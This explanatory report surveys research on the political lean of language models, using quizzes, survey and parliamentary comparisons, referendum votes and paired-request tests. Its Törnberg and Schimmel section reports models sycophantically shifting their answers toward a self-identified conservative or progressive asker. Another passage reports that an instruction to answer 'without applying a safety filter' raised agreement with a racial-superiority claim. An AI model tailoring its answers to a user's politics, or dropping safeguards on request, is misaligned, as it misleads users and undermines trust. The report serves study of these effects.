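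Even a few repetitions can be informative. If three people each try a request once and all get the reported reply, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule gives a lower limit of about 37 per cent for the reply's true rate, since 0.37³ is about 0.05. This calculation fails if 50 other people tried the request, got nothing unusual and did not report it. Three testers who agree beforehand to publish whatever they get therefore provide stronger evidence than three who come forward afterwards with matching screenshots.

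The third kind of support is an admission from the developer. Companies have little reason to confess to embarrassing outputs that never happened, so an admission like Google's over Gemini settles whether the images are genuine. An explanation of the cause is even more useful, because it helps to predict which other requests will go wrong. But even a confirmed cause does not show how often such outputs occur, and xAI did not give a rate for Grok's antisemitic posts.

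## Political questionnaires given to language models

To count every answer and not only the striking ones, researchers often give language models the political quizzes that people take online. The questions and answer options are fixed, so anyone can give the same quiz to dozens of models and compare the scores. Most models score left of centre. It is harder to establish why, or whose political views define the quiz's centre.

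### How a quiz turns answers into a score

Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates, asks whether Switzerland should introduce a national minimum wage of 4,000 francs a month. Suppose a quiz turns this into a statement with four possible answers. A researcher might score "strongly agree" as −2, "agree" as −1, "disagree" as +1 and "strongly disagree" as +2, so that negative numbers mean left. For a statement that the right supports, the signs are the other way round. The model's score is the average over all n answers:

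score = (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ) / n.

A model whose answers to four statements score −2, −1, +1 and −2 averages −1, which is clearly on the left. For a chart with two axes, the researcher averages the economic and social statements separately. The best-known quiz, the Political Compass, has 62 statements and places people between left and right on economics and between libertarian and authoritarian on social questions. Each axis runs from −10 to +10. The exact scoring is proprietary, so researchers submit the model's answers to the quiz's website.

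Chatbots often decline to answer political survey questions, so researchers push them to choose an answer. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) told each model that it was answering a standardized survey for academic research and had to return a single answer code without an explanation.

A score near zero is as ambiguous as a 5 on Timoneda's abortion scale, and it can also come from answers that have nothing to do with the statements. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) uses a design that places a model near the centre of the chart if it ignores the content, for example by always picking the first option. The larger post-trained models still came out mostly libertarian-left. According to the study, a small displacement from the centre mainly indicates a weak political signal.

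### Comparing models with real people

A negative score means only that the model is left of the point the quiz's designers treated as the middle. The second method compares the model's answers with those of real people. Suppose 80 per cent of Democrats and 30 per cent of Republicans support a higher minimum wage, and a model answers in favour in 70 of 100 runs. The model is 10 percentage points away from the Democrats and 40 from the Republicans. The researcher repeats the comparison over many survey questions and counts how often the model is closer to each party.

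*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) compares six models with respondents to the American Trends Panel, a large Pew Research Center survey. On the 293 questions that divided the parties most, every model was closer to Democrats 75 to 82 per cent of the time. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), in *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, also found a mismatch between ChatGPT's values and those of the average American.

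Politicians can serve as the yardstick too. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, gave Smartvote's questions to 66 models and compared their answers with those of 184 members of the Swiss parliament's lower house. Smartvote scores yes as 100, "rather yes" as 75, "rather no" as 25 and no as 0. Agreement between a model and a party is then

agreement = 100 × (1 − average of (model's answer − member's answer)² / 100²).

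If a model answers "rather yes" to the question on the minimum wage, its agreement score for that question is 94 with a member who answered yes and 44 with one who answered no.

All 66 models were left of the average member, and their answers generally agreed most with those of the Social Democrats and Greens and least with those of the right-wing Swiss People's Party. But when Barmettler placed the models and politicians on a map based on the main divisions among the politicians, the models' average position was nearest to two centrist parties, the Green Liberals and Die Mitte. The average member is some way to the right, partly because the People's Party supplied 58 of the 184 members. The same answers can therefore look left-wing or centrist depending on the calculation, and they did not predict how the models voted on real Swiss referendums.

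### Early results

The first studies of ChatGPT also found that it leaned left. Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte (2023) compared its answers with the positions of German and Dutch parties and called it pro-environmental and left-libertarian. David Rozado gave it 15 political quizzes in 2023 and extended the work to 24 models in 2024. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared models with American survey respondents and found that models with only their initial training leaned further right than the post-trained versions, a result that later became central to the argument about causes.

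In *Amazing, They All Lean Left* (2025), Neuman, Coleman and colleagues list a dozen papers that found a left lean and none that found the opposite. The title quotes the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's reaction to their results, but it slightly overstates them, because the team found no measurable lean in Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on a dozen established scales.

### Twenty-six models and three quizzes

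Sakhawat and colleagues gave 26 models three quizzes, ten times each: the Political Compass, SapplyValues (46 statements, with axes for economics, authority and cultural progressivism) and 8Values (70 statements, with four axes). On the Political Compass, 25 of the 26 models fell in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart. The exception was Command R, from the Canadian company Cohere, which was economically left and slightly authoritarian. Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model without a measurable lean in Neuman and colleagues' study, was fourth furthest left on economics.

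These scores differed much more between models than between runs of the same model. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, got the same economic score in all ten runs.

The three quizzes also rank the models similarly on economics, with correlations above 0.9, but they conflict on authority. SapplyValues put 21 of the 26 models on the authoritarian side, most of them only slightly, while the Political Compass rated nearly all of them libertarian. The table shows six of the models, with negative numbers meaning left or libertarian.

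| Model | Compass, economic | Compass, social | SapplyValues, economic | SapplyValues, authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −6.5 | −7.8 | −3.7 | +1.3 |
| GPT-5 | −5.4 | −6.1 | −2.0 | +1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −4.6 | −5.5 | −1.7 | +1.4 |
| DeepSeek V3 | −4.1 | −4.1 | −2.3 | +0.9 |
| Command R | −1.4 | +0.6 | −2.8 | +0.1 |
| Grok 4 | −0.4 | −5.8 | +1.5 | −4.4 |

The models' scores on the Compass's social axis had almost no correlation with the SapplyValues authority axis (0.03), but a much stronger one with cultural progressivism (0.72 or 0.64, depending on which of the paper's calculations is used). A model that accepts a fairly strong state can apparently still count as libertarian on the Compass because it gives liberal answers about culture. The label "libertarian left" is therefore misleading if it suggests hostility to government.

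The lean also appeared when models were not forced to choose an answer. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (2026) let eight models write freely and recorded which arguments they covered, put first and developed at length. All eight were libertarian-left, some by small margins. GPT-4o opened with a left-wing argument 61 per cent of the time on economic subjects, and Grok 4 did so 52 per cent of the time.

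### Grok and the conservative chatbots

Grok 4 was the only one of the 26 models to score right of centre on economics in SapplyValues, and it did so in 8Values too. It also differed from the other chatbots in Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, which compares seven chatbots as they were in late 2025. The researchers asked every question three times in new chats and entered the most frequent answer into two quizzes. If a chatbot declined to choose an answer, they repeated the instruction up to five times.

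On the Political Compass, Grok had moved clearly to the right since Rozado's earlier tests, while the other mainstream chatbots that answered were still left of centre. But on a 16-question Pew quiz that sorts Americans into political types, Grok came out as an "establishment liberal". Gemini refused every question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the previous version, so both are hard to compare with the others.

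Other tests of Grok are just as mixed. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), which uses role-play instead of a quiz, seven of eight models leaned left. Grok averaged slightly right of centre, but its answers varied so much that this lean could be due to chance. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) cites one study that found Grok leaned left like most other models and another that found it was the only right-leaning model of eight. Some of this variation may reflect real differences in Grok's behaviour, because xAI rewrote its instructions several times in 2025, and Brookings used the apps while Sakhawat and colleagues used the API.

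The other two chatbots in the Brookings test came from conservative social media companies. Arya, from Gab, gave conservative answers to almost everything and got the most right-wing result the Pew quiz offers. It also changed its answer between runs on 42.5 per cent of the questions. Truth Search, from Donald Trump's Truth Social, cited only a few, mostly conservative outlets, yet the Pew quiz classed it as "outsider left". It runs on the search engine Perplexity, and restricting the sources evidently did not change the model's answers.

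### Which party to vote for

*Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*, from the University of Copenhagen, describes two tests from February and March 2026, around Denmark's general election. The first used a Danish newspaper's quiz for election candidates. All the models, including those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, placed at the centre or left of centre, close to the Social Democrats and The Alternative, a green party. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026), a Swedish study of writing tasks, also found the Social Democrats numerically closest to all six of its models, but no difference between parties was statistically clear.

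In the second Danish test, the team created fictitious voters from real candidates' quiz answers and asked chatbots which party each voter should choose. The chatbots recommended the Red–Green Alliance on the far left, the Moderates in the centre and Liberal Alliance on the right disproportionately often. Some models never chose the Conservatives, the centre-right Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a voter's first choice.

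A simple lean to the left would not explain this pattern, because a model that steered everyone leftwards would be unlikely to favour Liberal Alliance, which wants lower taxes and a smaller state. The chatbots may just have learned more about some parties than about others. Stephanie Brandl, who led the study, points out that most models learn mainly from English-language sources, so nobody knows how much they have learned about Danish politics.

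A Japanese experiment supports that explanation. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026) reports that during the February 2026 election, five models from three companies overwhelmingly recommended the Japanese Communist Party to voters with left-leaning views. The researchers attributed this to the sources the models could access. A chatbot's own score on a political questionnaire is therefore a poor guide to which party it will recommend.

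### Proposed causes of the lean

One explanation is that models reproduce the politics of the text they learn from. Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in every training collection they examined. They measured the models' stances on 239 statements from European voting-advice sites, asking about each statement 2,160 times in varied forms. For one model, OLMo 3, the correlation between answers and training text was 0.91 before post-training and 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. The texts took their weakest overall position on law and order, and so did the models. These results fit the idea that the text caused the lean, but a direct test would require retraining a model on politically balanced text and repeating the questionnaire.

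Post-training is the other main suspect. Sakhawat and colleagues compared two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 before and after it:

| Measure | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Compass, economic (negative = left) | −0.6 to −1.0 | −0.5 to −4.2 |
| Compass, social (negative = libertarian) | −4.6 to −1.3 | −4.3 to −2.7 |
| SapplyValues, economic (negative = left) | −2.0 to −3.0 | +2.3 to −1.7 |
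| SapplyValues, cultural (positive = progressive) | 0.0 to +2.2 | −3.1 to +2.8 |

After post-training, both models moved left on economics and became more progressive on culture, but less libertarian on the Compass. A model without post-training seldom gives a usable answer, so the team used the permitted answer with the highest probability. The post-trained smaller model scores −1.0 on economics by this method and −3.7 when it answers the quiz directly. That difference is larger than the one post-training produced.

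Neuman and colleagues ran a similar comparison on a small Llama 3.1 model and found the post-trained version 11 per cent more liberal on average. Most of that shift comes from a sexism scale, on which the original model strongly agreed with every statement and the post-trained one rejected them. Without that scale, the average shift is about 3 per cent, and four of the 12 scales moved in the conservative direction. A model that tends to agree with any statement it is shown would also score high on the sexism scale, so some of the apparent change may be an improvement in following instructions.

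Rozado (2025) found in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that models without post-training scored near the centre on three quizzes but showed a mild left lean in their policy proposals, vocabulary and tone towards politicians. Incoherent quiz answers could have hidden this lean. Post-training therefore seems to have strengthened an existing lean, at least in these models.

Further training can shift a model's political scores considerably. Two versions that Rozado included for contrast, one trained on left-wing material and the other on right-wing material, scored as their makers intended. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), extra training on right-coded data erased or reversed the left-wing score of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. One version agreed most with the furthest-right party in the German parliament, although its extra training data was about music. This shows that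 a developer could shift a model's politics unintentionally, but not that commercial chatbots acquired their lean this way.

The suspected source of bias within post-training is the people who rate answers. Fulay and colleagues tested three published reward models trained on human ratings, using 13,855 pairs of left-wing and right-wing statements on the same topics. All three scored the left-wing statements higher on average, especially on climate change and animal rights, but scored the right-wing ones higher on taxes. An OpenAI model wrote the statements, and it may have argued the left-wing positions more persuasively.

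Even if the ratings favour the left, the raters need not be left-wing. Neuman and colleagues suggest that company guidelines reward answers that avoid harm and exclusion, concerns that liberals tend to stress. In an earlier University of Copenhagen study (2024), Brandl similarly argued that a push towards uncontroversial answers may favour positions more common on the left. Neuman and colleagues also asked the models to explain their lean, and the models mentioned human feedback, but those replies are no better as evidence than ChatGPT's stated reasons for refusing the Trump poem.

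A last possibility is that training a model to be truthful pushes it left. Fulay and colleagues trained 12 reward models, one for each combination of three model sizes and four collections of true and false statements, and 11 of them scored left-wing statements higher. They had first removed the political material, which made up at most about 2 per cent of any collection. They also checked whether a very simple model that uses only short runs of words would pick up the same lean from differences in style. It did for one collection but not clearly for the other three.

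Accuracy alone is not a good explanation for the higher scores of left-wing statements. If it were, the gap should be widest on topics where the facts are best established. But the gap was wider on labour unions than on climate change, and right-wing statements scored higher on the death penalty. The team did not determine the cause.

### What agreement between developers rules out

The 66 models Barmettler tested came from 27 families and five countries, including China. Neither a model's country nor whether it was open or closed made a detectable difference to its political position. Because the pattern appears in competing companies' models, one company's decision to build a left-wing chatbot cannot explain it.

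Similar decisions at several companies could make their models answer alike, and so could similar training text. Ceron and colleagues found that the political stances in four text collections correlated at 0.96 on average. Models trained on such similar text will tend to resemble one another whatever their makers intend, so 66 models provide much less evidence than 66 independent tests would. In Barmettler's study, the leading models' answers were more alike than those of politicians from the same party.

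The general pattern also does not rule out that a particular company intended its model's position. Shared text may explain why most models are on the left, but it does not explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored −6.5 on economics and Grok 4 scored −0.4. Investigators would need other evidence to establish intent, such as the instructions a developer gave its raters or, in Grok's case, the published prompts and Musk's promises to change its answers.

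## Why questionnaire scores change with the wording, the asker and the task

A model's score on a political quiz usually comes from forcing it to choose one of the fixed answers. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) objected to this method in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* because a model that would not normally pick a side may behave differently when it has to. They found 12 earlier studies that gave the Political Compass to language models, and ten of those had forced the choice.

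### Forced answers and reworded questions

Röttger and colleagues gave ten models the quiz's 62 statements and the four answer options, without telling them to pick one. Three of the four OpenAI models never picked an option, and the fourth did so once. Even the most compliant model, from the French company Mistral, picked none for about a quarter of the statements. The team read 100 of the replies without a valid choice. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. Sixty-three replies argued both sides, 22 argued one side, and only six were refusals.

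The results also depended on how the team tried to force an answer. Their instructions ranged from simply ordering the model to pick an option to warning that the user would lose their job and their grandmother would die if it didn't. Both versions of GPT-4 still almost never picked an option. Meta's Llama 2 models obeyed the plain order but stopped answering when the prompt included a warning of bad consequences.

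Finally, the team reworded the question that came before each statement in ten ways that barely changed its meaning. When they asked how Mistral's model "perceives" a statement instead of asking for its "perspective", its economic score moved from −3.6 to −6.0 and its social score from −5.2 to −3.5. Between two other wordings, GPT-3.5's economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4. Each model moved about 3 points on a chart whose axes are 20 points long, which is more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the quiz's own 2020 chart. GPT-3.5 agreed with 23 of the 62 statements under some wordings and disagreed with them under others. But both models stayed in the libertarian-left quarter of the chart under all ten wordings.

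### How wording can matter and still explain little

Two years later, Sakhawat and colleagues tested ten opening prompts derived from that study on seven of the 26 models in their audit. Differences between models accounted for 90 to 98 per cent of the variance, a measure of how spread out the scores were, and differences between prompts accounted for less than 2 per cent.

Wording can account for a small share of the variance and still shift one model's score substantially. Suppose two models average −6 and −1, and a change of wording moves each score by one point, from half a point above its average to half a point below. The variance between the models is 2.5² = 6.25, and the variance from the wording is 0.5² = 0.25. Differences between the models therefore account for 6.25/6.5, or 96 per cent, of the total variance, even though the change of wording triples the second model's score from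 −0.5 to −1.5.

The calculation also counts a shift as an effect of wording only if the models share it. In Röttger and colleagues' test, Mistral's model scored further left with "perceives" than with the alternative wording, while GPT-3.5 scored further right. Averaging over models cancels out opposite shifts like these. Sakhawat and colleagues changed only the opening prompt, not the quiz statements, because rewording a standardized question can change what it measures. Their result is good evidence that the quizzes can rank models that are far apart, but a difference of a point or two between models could come from the prompt.

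*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues) also found that phrasing significantly changed the scores, while the usual settings for generating text had little effect. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) reversed 200 yes-or-no questions so that "yes" became the conservative answer. When they then tried to push the models left or right, most of the models shifted in unexpected ways. The researchers suspect the models had partly learned to recognize the questionnaire.

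*Navigating the digital spectrum* made the broadest check of stability, giving eight open models from Google and Alibaba the Political Compass in 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer labels and option order. The larger models remained libertarian-left on average, but changing the language alone often moved a score by 0.5 to 0.8 points. Option order can have a larger effect. A model that always picked the first option in the usual order, whatever the statement, would score more than 4 points from the centre on the social axis. In chat, an unusual instruction to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter" raised agreement with a claim of racial superiority by an average of 1.3 steps on the four-step scale.

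The same study found that a low temperature can make scores look more reliable than they are. The model repeats its answers when the prompt stays the same, but small changes to the prompt affect those answers more. Identical scores in repeated runs, such as Claude Sonnet 4's ten matching results in economics, therefore do not guarantee the same score under another prompt.

Forcing a choice does not seem to create the left lean. When the models first wrote a free answer in English and then classified it, they scored on average 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than in direct multiple choice. Those differences could be due to chance, because only 12 prompts per model matched exactly. When Alibaba's models reasoned before answering, they scored 1.9 points further left and 1.5 points more libertarian than their multiple-choice scores.

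### Loaded words and premises

People who disagree about politics often use different words for the same thing. In *Framing the Narrative*, Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of questions that differed only in such terms, for example "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". They tested ten models on ten topics from the United States, Britain and Australia, in both multiple-choice and free-text formats.

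The models' answers usually moved towards the side that used the term, by an average of 0.74 points between the two versions on a five-point scale. Changing the term reversed the side the model supported in 16.9 per cent of pairs among seven open models and 4.2 per cent among three closed models. The closed models differed widely. In multiple choice, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna reversed its position in 20.9 per cent of pairs, while Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did so in at most 0.9 per cent.

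Political assumptions in the question had a larger effect, averaging 1.14 points. A question might assume that immigration strains public services or that it helps the economy. But the multiple-choice versions were separate statements, and a model can reasonably agree with both. The result for loaded terms is easier to interpret because the policy question stays the same.

### When the asker is a conservative Republican

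*Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, by Petter Törnberg and Michelle Schimmel, tests whether chatbots answer the same question differently depending on who asks it. Sycophancy here means giving the answer the user seems to want. In April 2026 the researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1 through the API, without a system prompt. They collected 30,990 responses to the Political Compass, 25 items from Pew's political typology quiz and 1,540 questions from Pew's American Trends Panel.

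On the panel questions, the measure of a model's distance from each party's supporters takes account of the order of the answer options. Suppose a question has four ordered options, a model picks the first, and the Democrats split evenly between the first and second. Half of the Democrats would have to move one step to match the model, out of a possible three, so the distance is 0.5/3, or about 0.17.

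When they had no information about the asker, all six models leaned left on all three instruments. The researchers then took the 500 panel questions that divided the parties most and put one sentence before each, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

| How the asker introduced themselves | Questions on which the models were closer to Democrats | How often the models thought the asker wanted the Democratic answer |
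|---|---|---|
| As a progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| No introduction | 70–77% | 75% |
| As a conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The middle column gives the range across the six models. The last column gives an average from a follow-up on the 30 most divisive questions.

When the asker was introduced as a Republican, the share of questions on which a model was closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models were then closer to Republicans on most questions. Five of them also crossed to the right of centre on the Political Compass, while GPT-4o moved right but stayed left of centre. When the asker was introduced as a progressive, the share rose by only 10 to 17 points. Measured by average distance, the models moved about one-eighth as far towards Democrats as they did towards Republicans.

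The phrase "As a conservative Republican" is slightly ambiguous, because a model could treat it as an instruction to answer like one. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably explains some of the effect. But the models' answers also shifted right, though less far, when the asker claimed to be a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation, and that claim is not an instruction to play a role.

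Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a similar effect with invented biographies of users. Stating a user's political ideology changed the answers far more than stating their race, gender, age or education. Liberal and conservative users got answers 0.61 to 1.48 points apart on the five-point scale, depending on the model.

### The inferred asker and the ceiling

Törnberg and Schimmel argue that the default prompt is not neutral, because a bare multiple-choice question resembles a survey and the model responds as if a researcher had asked it and expected a left-leaning answer. When they asked models to describe the likely asker, 94 per cent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or similar figure, and most cited the multiple-choice format as the clue. As the table shows, the models said that an unidentified asker wanted the Democratic answer nearly as often as they said this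 of a progressive asker.

The evidence for this account is suggestive but incomplete. The models rated the default asker's politics at 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, almost exactly the middle. A model whose training favoured the Democratic answer might also report that the asker wants that answer, so a match between the two does not prove that the expectation caused the answer. Introducing the asker as a university researcher who audits AI changed the results by 5 points at most. This could mean that the models already treat the default asker as a researcher, or that the introduction has little effect on them.

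The lopsided result could also reflect a ceiling, because a model that is already closer to Democrats on 75 per cent of questions can rise by only 25 percentage points but fall by 75. Consistent with this, the models that leaned furthest left by default moved furthest right for the Republican (a correlation of 0.80) and moved least for the progressive (−0.79). Törnberg and Schimmel use these figures to argue against the rival theory that the models have a fixed left-wing ideology and resist conservative users. The figures are evidence against that theory, but with only six models, a correlation of 0.80 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

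The ceiling also removes one reason to think chatbots answer as if the asker were progressive, since the progressive introduction would have had little effect either way. But the ceiling may not apply generally. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, loaded terms and premises from the side liberals favoured moved answers further from the survey baseline (0.74 points) than those from the other side (0.23 points). The baseline used different questions, so this comparison is rough.

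Törnberg and Schimmel still call the default lean real because it appeared in every model, on all three instruments and in four further runs of the main test. They also point out that agreement counts as right-wing for 36 of the Political Compass statements and as left-wing for only 20. A tendency to agree should therefore push scores to the right, yet all six models scored on the left.

When the asker was introduced as "an ordinary American answering a survey" or as a retiree, answers to the 30 most divisive questions moved away from Democrats by only about 0.03 in average distance, compared with 0.47 when the asker was introduced as a conservative Republican. Introducing the asker as a student with civics homework made almost no difference. So the lean does not depend on the model assuming the asker is an academic, although all three introductions mentioned a survey or schoolwork. A questionnaire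 score describes what a model tells someone who has not revealed their politics, and is a poor guide to what it would tell a committed conservative.

### Voting in Swiss referendums

Questionnaires cover general proposals, while voters in a referendum accept or reject a specific law. Barmettler found that all 66 models tested on Smartvote leaned left, and also tested nine leading models on 48 federal referendums held between March 2021 and March 2026. In the main test, Barmettler gave each model the short German summary from the official voters' booklet. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 per cent of these requests, so Barmettler dropped it, leaving eight models.

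A model's position on Smartvote did not predict whether it would vote with the left or the right on the referendums. On Smartvote, the eight models agreed with the Social Democrats 4 percentage points more than with the centrist party Die Mitte. On the referendums, they agreed with Die Mitte 22 points more than with the Social Democrats, judging by the parties' official voting recommendations. Their agreement with the centre-right FDP barely fell. Claude Opus 4.6 was the exception, as it agreed most with the Green Liberals on both tests.

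Barmettler favours the explanation that models endorse progressive principles but become cautious when a proposal has costs. Grok 4.20 voted yes on only three of the 48 proposals and Mistral Large on eight. Grok rejected 91 per cent of the progressive proposals and 94 per cent of the conservative ones, so its votes seem to reflect a tendency to reject change rather than a preference for either side.

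Such caution can look like a political position. Suppose one party recommends yes on 30 of 48 proposals and another on 20. A model that always votes no agrees with the first party 18 times and with the second 28 times, whatever the proposals are about. According to Barmettler, left-wing parties recommend change more often, so a cautious model will tend to agree with their opponents. This explains Grok and Mistral much better than the other six models, which voted yes 45 to 65 per cent of the time and also moved away from the left.

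Some models may have memorised the referendum results. GPT-5.4 voted with the national majority in 47 of the 48 referendums. Barmettler argues that memorisation cannot explain the shift to the centre, because knowing the result does not determine which party a model agrees with. But if centrist parties are usually on the winning side, a model that recalls the results will agree with those parties most. Barmettler also compared referendums held before and after each model's release and found no significant drop in agreement with the results. However, the paper gives figures for only two models, and each had only eight referendums after its release, too few to rule out memorisation.

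Other research finds that questionnaire scores can be a poor guide to behaviour on different tasks. In Sakhawat and colleagues' audit, a model's political scores did not significantly predict its errors in labelling the bias of news articles. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* tested 11 models with psychological questionnaires. It found that answers given in one conversation could predict behaviour in another if training had shaped that behaviour, as with implicit bias, but not if the behaviour depended heavily on context, as with sycophancy.

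### Motions in three parliaments

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, 2026) also used real votes, but the models it tested still leaned left. The team collected 2,701 motions from the Dutch parliament, 10,584 from Norway's and 2,480 from Spain's. They removed the persuasive introductions and told each model to vote for or against what remained. On the Spanish motions, the models could also abstain.

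In all three countries, the models agreed most with left-wing parties and least with right-wing and far-right ones. Smaller models sometimes changed their votes when the team reworded the prompt for the Dutch and Norwegian motions, but the overall pattern did not change.

Chen and colleagues placed the models on a political map by working out how parties' votes related to experts' ratings of those parties, then applying the same relationship to the models' votes. The models came out centre-left on economics. In the Netherlands, they were near the social-liberal D66 on economics but closer to moderate Christian parties on social and cultural questions. As with Smartvote, counting agreements makes the models look further left than placing them on a map does.

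The team also tested whether naming a motion's sponsor changed the vote. For each party, they calculated

bias = 100 × (votes for with the party named − votes for with no party named) / number of motions.

Naming a right-wing or far-right party usually lowered support for the same text. The effect was strong in GPT-4o mini in all three countries. A preference for left-wing policies cannot explain the drop, because the policy stayed the same.

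*Benchmarking Gender and Political Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models to predict how individual members of the European Parliament had voted. The predictions were more accurate for left-leaning and centrist groups than for others. The task measures how well a model can imitate politicians, and a model could do that well without sharing their views.

### Why the two vote studies disagree

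The studies differ most obviously in the models they tested. Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini and small open models, most with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while Barmettler used the leading models of early 2026. Those leading models also leaned left on Smartvote, so it would be wrong to conclude that newer models have simply become centrist.

The answer format is a less likely cause of the fall in agreement with the left. The models Barmettler tested had four answer options on Smartvote and two on the referendums, which may have exaggerated the fall. But Chen and colleagues also offered only two options in the Netherlands and Norway, and their models' answers were still closer to the left's.

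The two studies also used different kinds of proposal. Swiss referendums get heavy news coverage, so a model may well have learned the results in training. It is much less likely to have learned the result of any one of the 10,584 Norwegian motions. A tendency to say yes or no could also matter in both studies, because a model that approves most motions will agree with parties that vote for a lot of them, and one that rejects change will agree with parties that oppose it.

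The mix of topics affects the score because models do not lean left on everything. *Beyond Prompt Brittleness* (2024), which used voting-advice questions from seven European countries, found left-wing answers on welfare and the environment, right-wing answers on law and order, and no consistent position on migration or foreign policy. On Smartvote, the models Barmettler tested were clearly left of centre in nine of 13 policy areas; the exceptions included security and foreign policy. A questionnaire with more proposals about policing and fewer about welfare would make the same model look more conservative.

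Finally, the result depends on which parties a model is compared with. In the Swedish study *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, GPT was almost exactly as close to the Centre Party as to the Social Democrats, and Grok was almost exactly as close to the centre-right Moderates as to the Social Democrats. Calling either model a Social Democrat would give too much weight to a tiny difference.

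Giving Barmettler's models the Dutch, Norwegian and Spanish motions would be the best way to separate these explanations. If the models still voted with the left, the Swiss result would probably come from something about the referendums, such as memorised results. If they moved to the centre, the difference between the two sets of models would be the more likely cause.

### The language of the question

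Barmettler also gave the models the official summaries in Switzerland's four national languages. GPT-5.4 and Claude nearly always voted the same way in all four, but Llama and Mistral often did not.

| Model | Same vote in all languages | Yes in German | Yes in French | Yes in Italian | Yes in Romansh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.9% | 48% | 48% | 46% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.8% | 50% | 46% | 50% | 48% |
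| Grok 4.20 | 83.3% | 6% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 58.3% | 65% | 54% | 94% | 58% |
| Mistral Large | 50.0% | 17% | 19% | 38% | 82% |

Mistral's bias against change in German disappeared in Romansh, a language with about 60,000 regular speakers. However, Mistral refused 42 per cent of the Romansh requests, and counting those refusals as no would put its share of yes votes at about 48 per cent. The models' German and French answers did not differ in the way that German-speaking and French-speaking voters did, so there is no sign that the models were adopting the politics of each language community. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, changing the language also shifted the scores, but it usually did not change the relative positions of left-wing and right-wing role-play.

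Translating a questionnaire can change models' answers without shifting them all in the same political direction. In *Large Means Left* (2025), translating a German voting-advice quiz into English changed two Llama 2 models' agreement with the parties by about 6 percentage points on average. The language also affected two Llama 3 models, but did not clearly move them to the left or right.

Language can also determine whether a model answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 98 per cent of requests with the short referendum summaries in German, but 54 per cent in Romansh. With the full German booklet, which includes the arguments on both sides, it refused only 13 per cent. A researcher who used only the short German text would have almost no Gemini votes to analyse, while the full booklet would provide enough to compare Gemini with every party.

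## Tests that send matched requests from both political sides

Questionnaires test which opinions a model expresses, but most people use chatbots for help with tasks. The users who requested a poem about Trump and then one about Biden were testing that help with a matched pair of requests. Developers and academics now make the same comparison with hundreds or thousands of requests written in advance, and they include every reply in their results.

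### Anthropic's 1,350 pairs

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics and nine types of task, enough for one pair per topic and task. The tasks range from persuasive essays and funny stories to questions about what research supports a claim. One pair concerns Democratic and Republican healthcare policies. The test works as follows:

1. The software sends the two requests separately and collects one reply to each.
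2. A model grader (a language model that scores another model's outputs) compares the replies and estimates how likely it is that they are even-handed, with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this in the main test.
3. The grader also checks the replies for opposing perspectives, such as caveats and counter-arguments, and for refusals.
4. The software turns each estimate into a yes or no, with 0.5 as the dividing line, as Anthropic explains in the notes that accompany the code. The final score is the percentage of yeses.

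A pair that the grader considers barely even-handed counts as much as a perfect one. A score of 95 per cent means that about 1,280 pairs passed, but it does not show which side got the worse reply in the other 70 or so. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which reuses Anthropic's scoring instructions, does show which side got more refusals or caveats. It subtracts the score for the reply in favour of a position from the score for the reply against it, so a positive number means that the side against got more of them.

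| Model | Even-handed pairs | System prompt | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | No | Lowest setting |
| Grok 4 | 96% | Yes | On |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | Yes | Off |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | Yes | Off |
| GPT-5 | 89% | No | Low |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | Yes | Not stated |

Anthropic treats the top four as roughly equal. Llama 4 failed about 460 pairs, and refusals can explain only some of those failures. It refused 9 per cent of the requests, or about 243 out of 2,700, the highest rate in the test. Even if every refusal caused a different pair to fail, more than 200 pairs would remain in which Llama answered both requests but gave one side noticeably better help.

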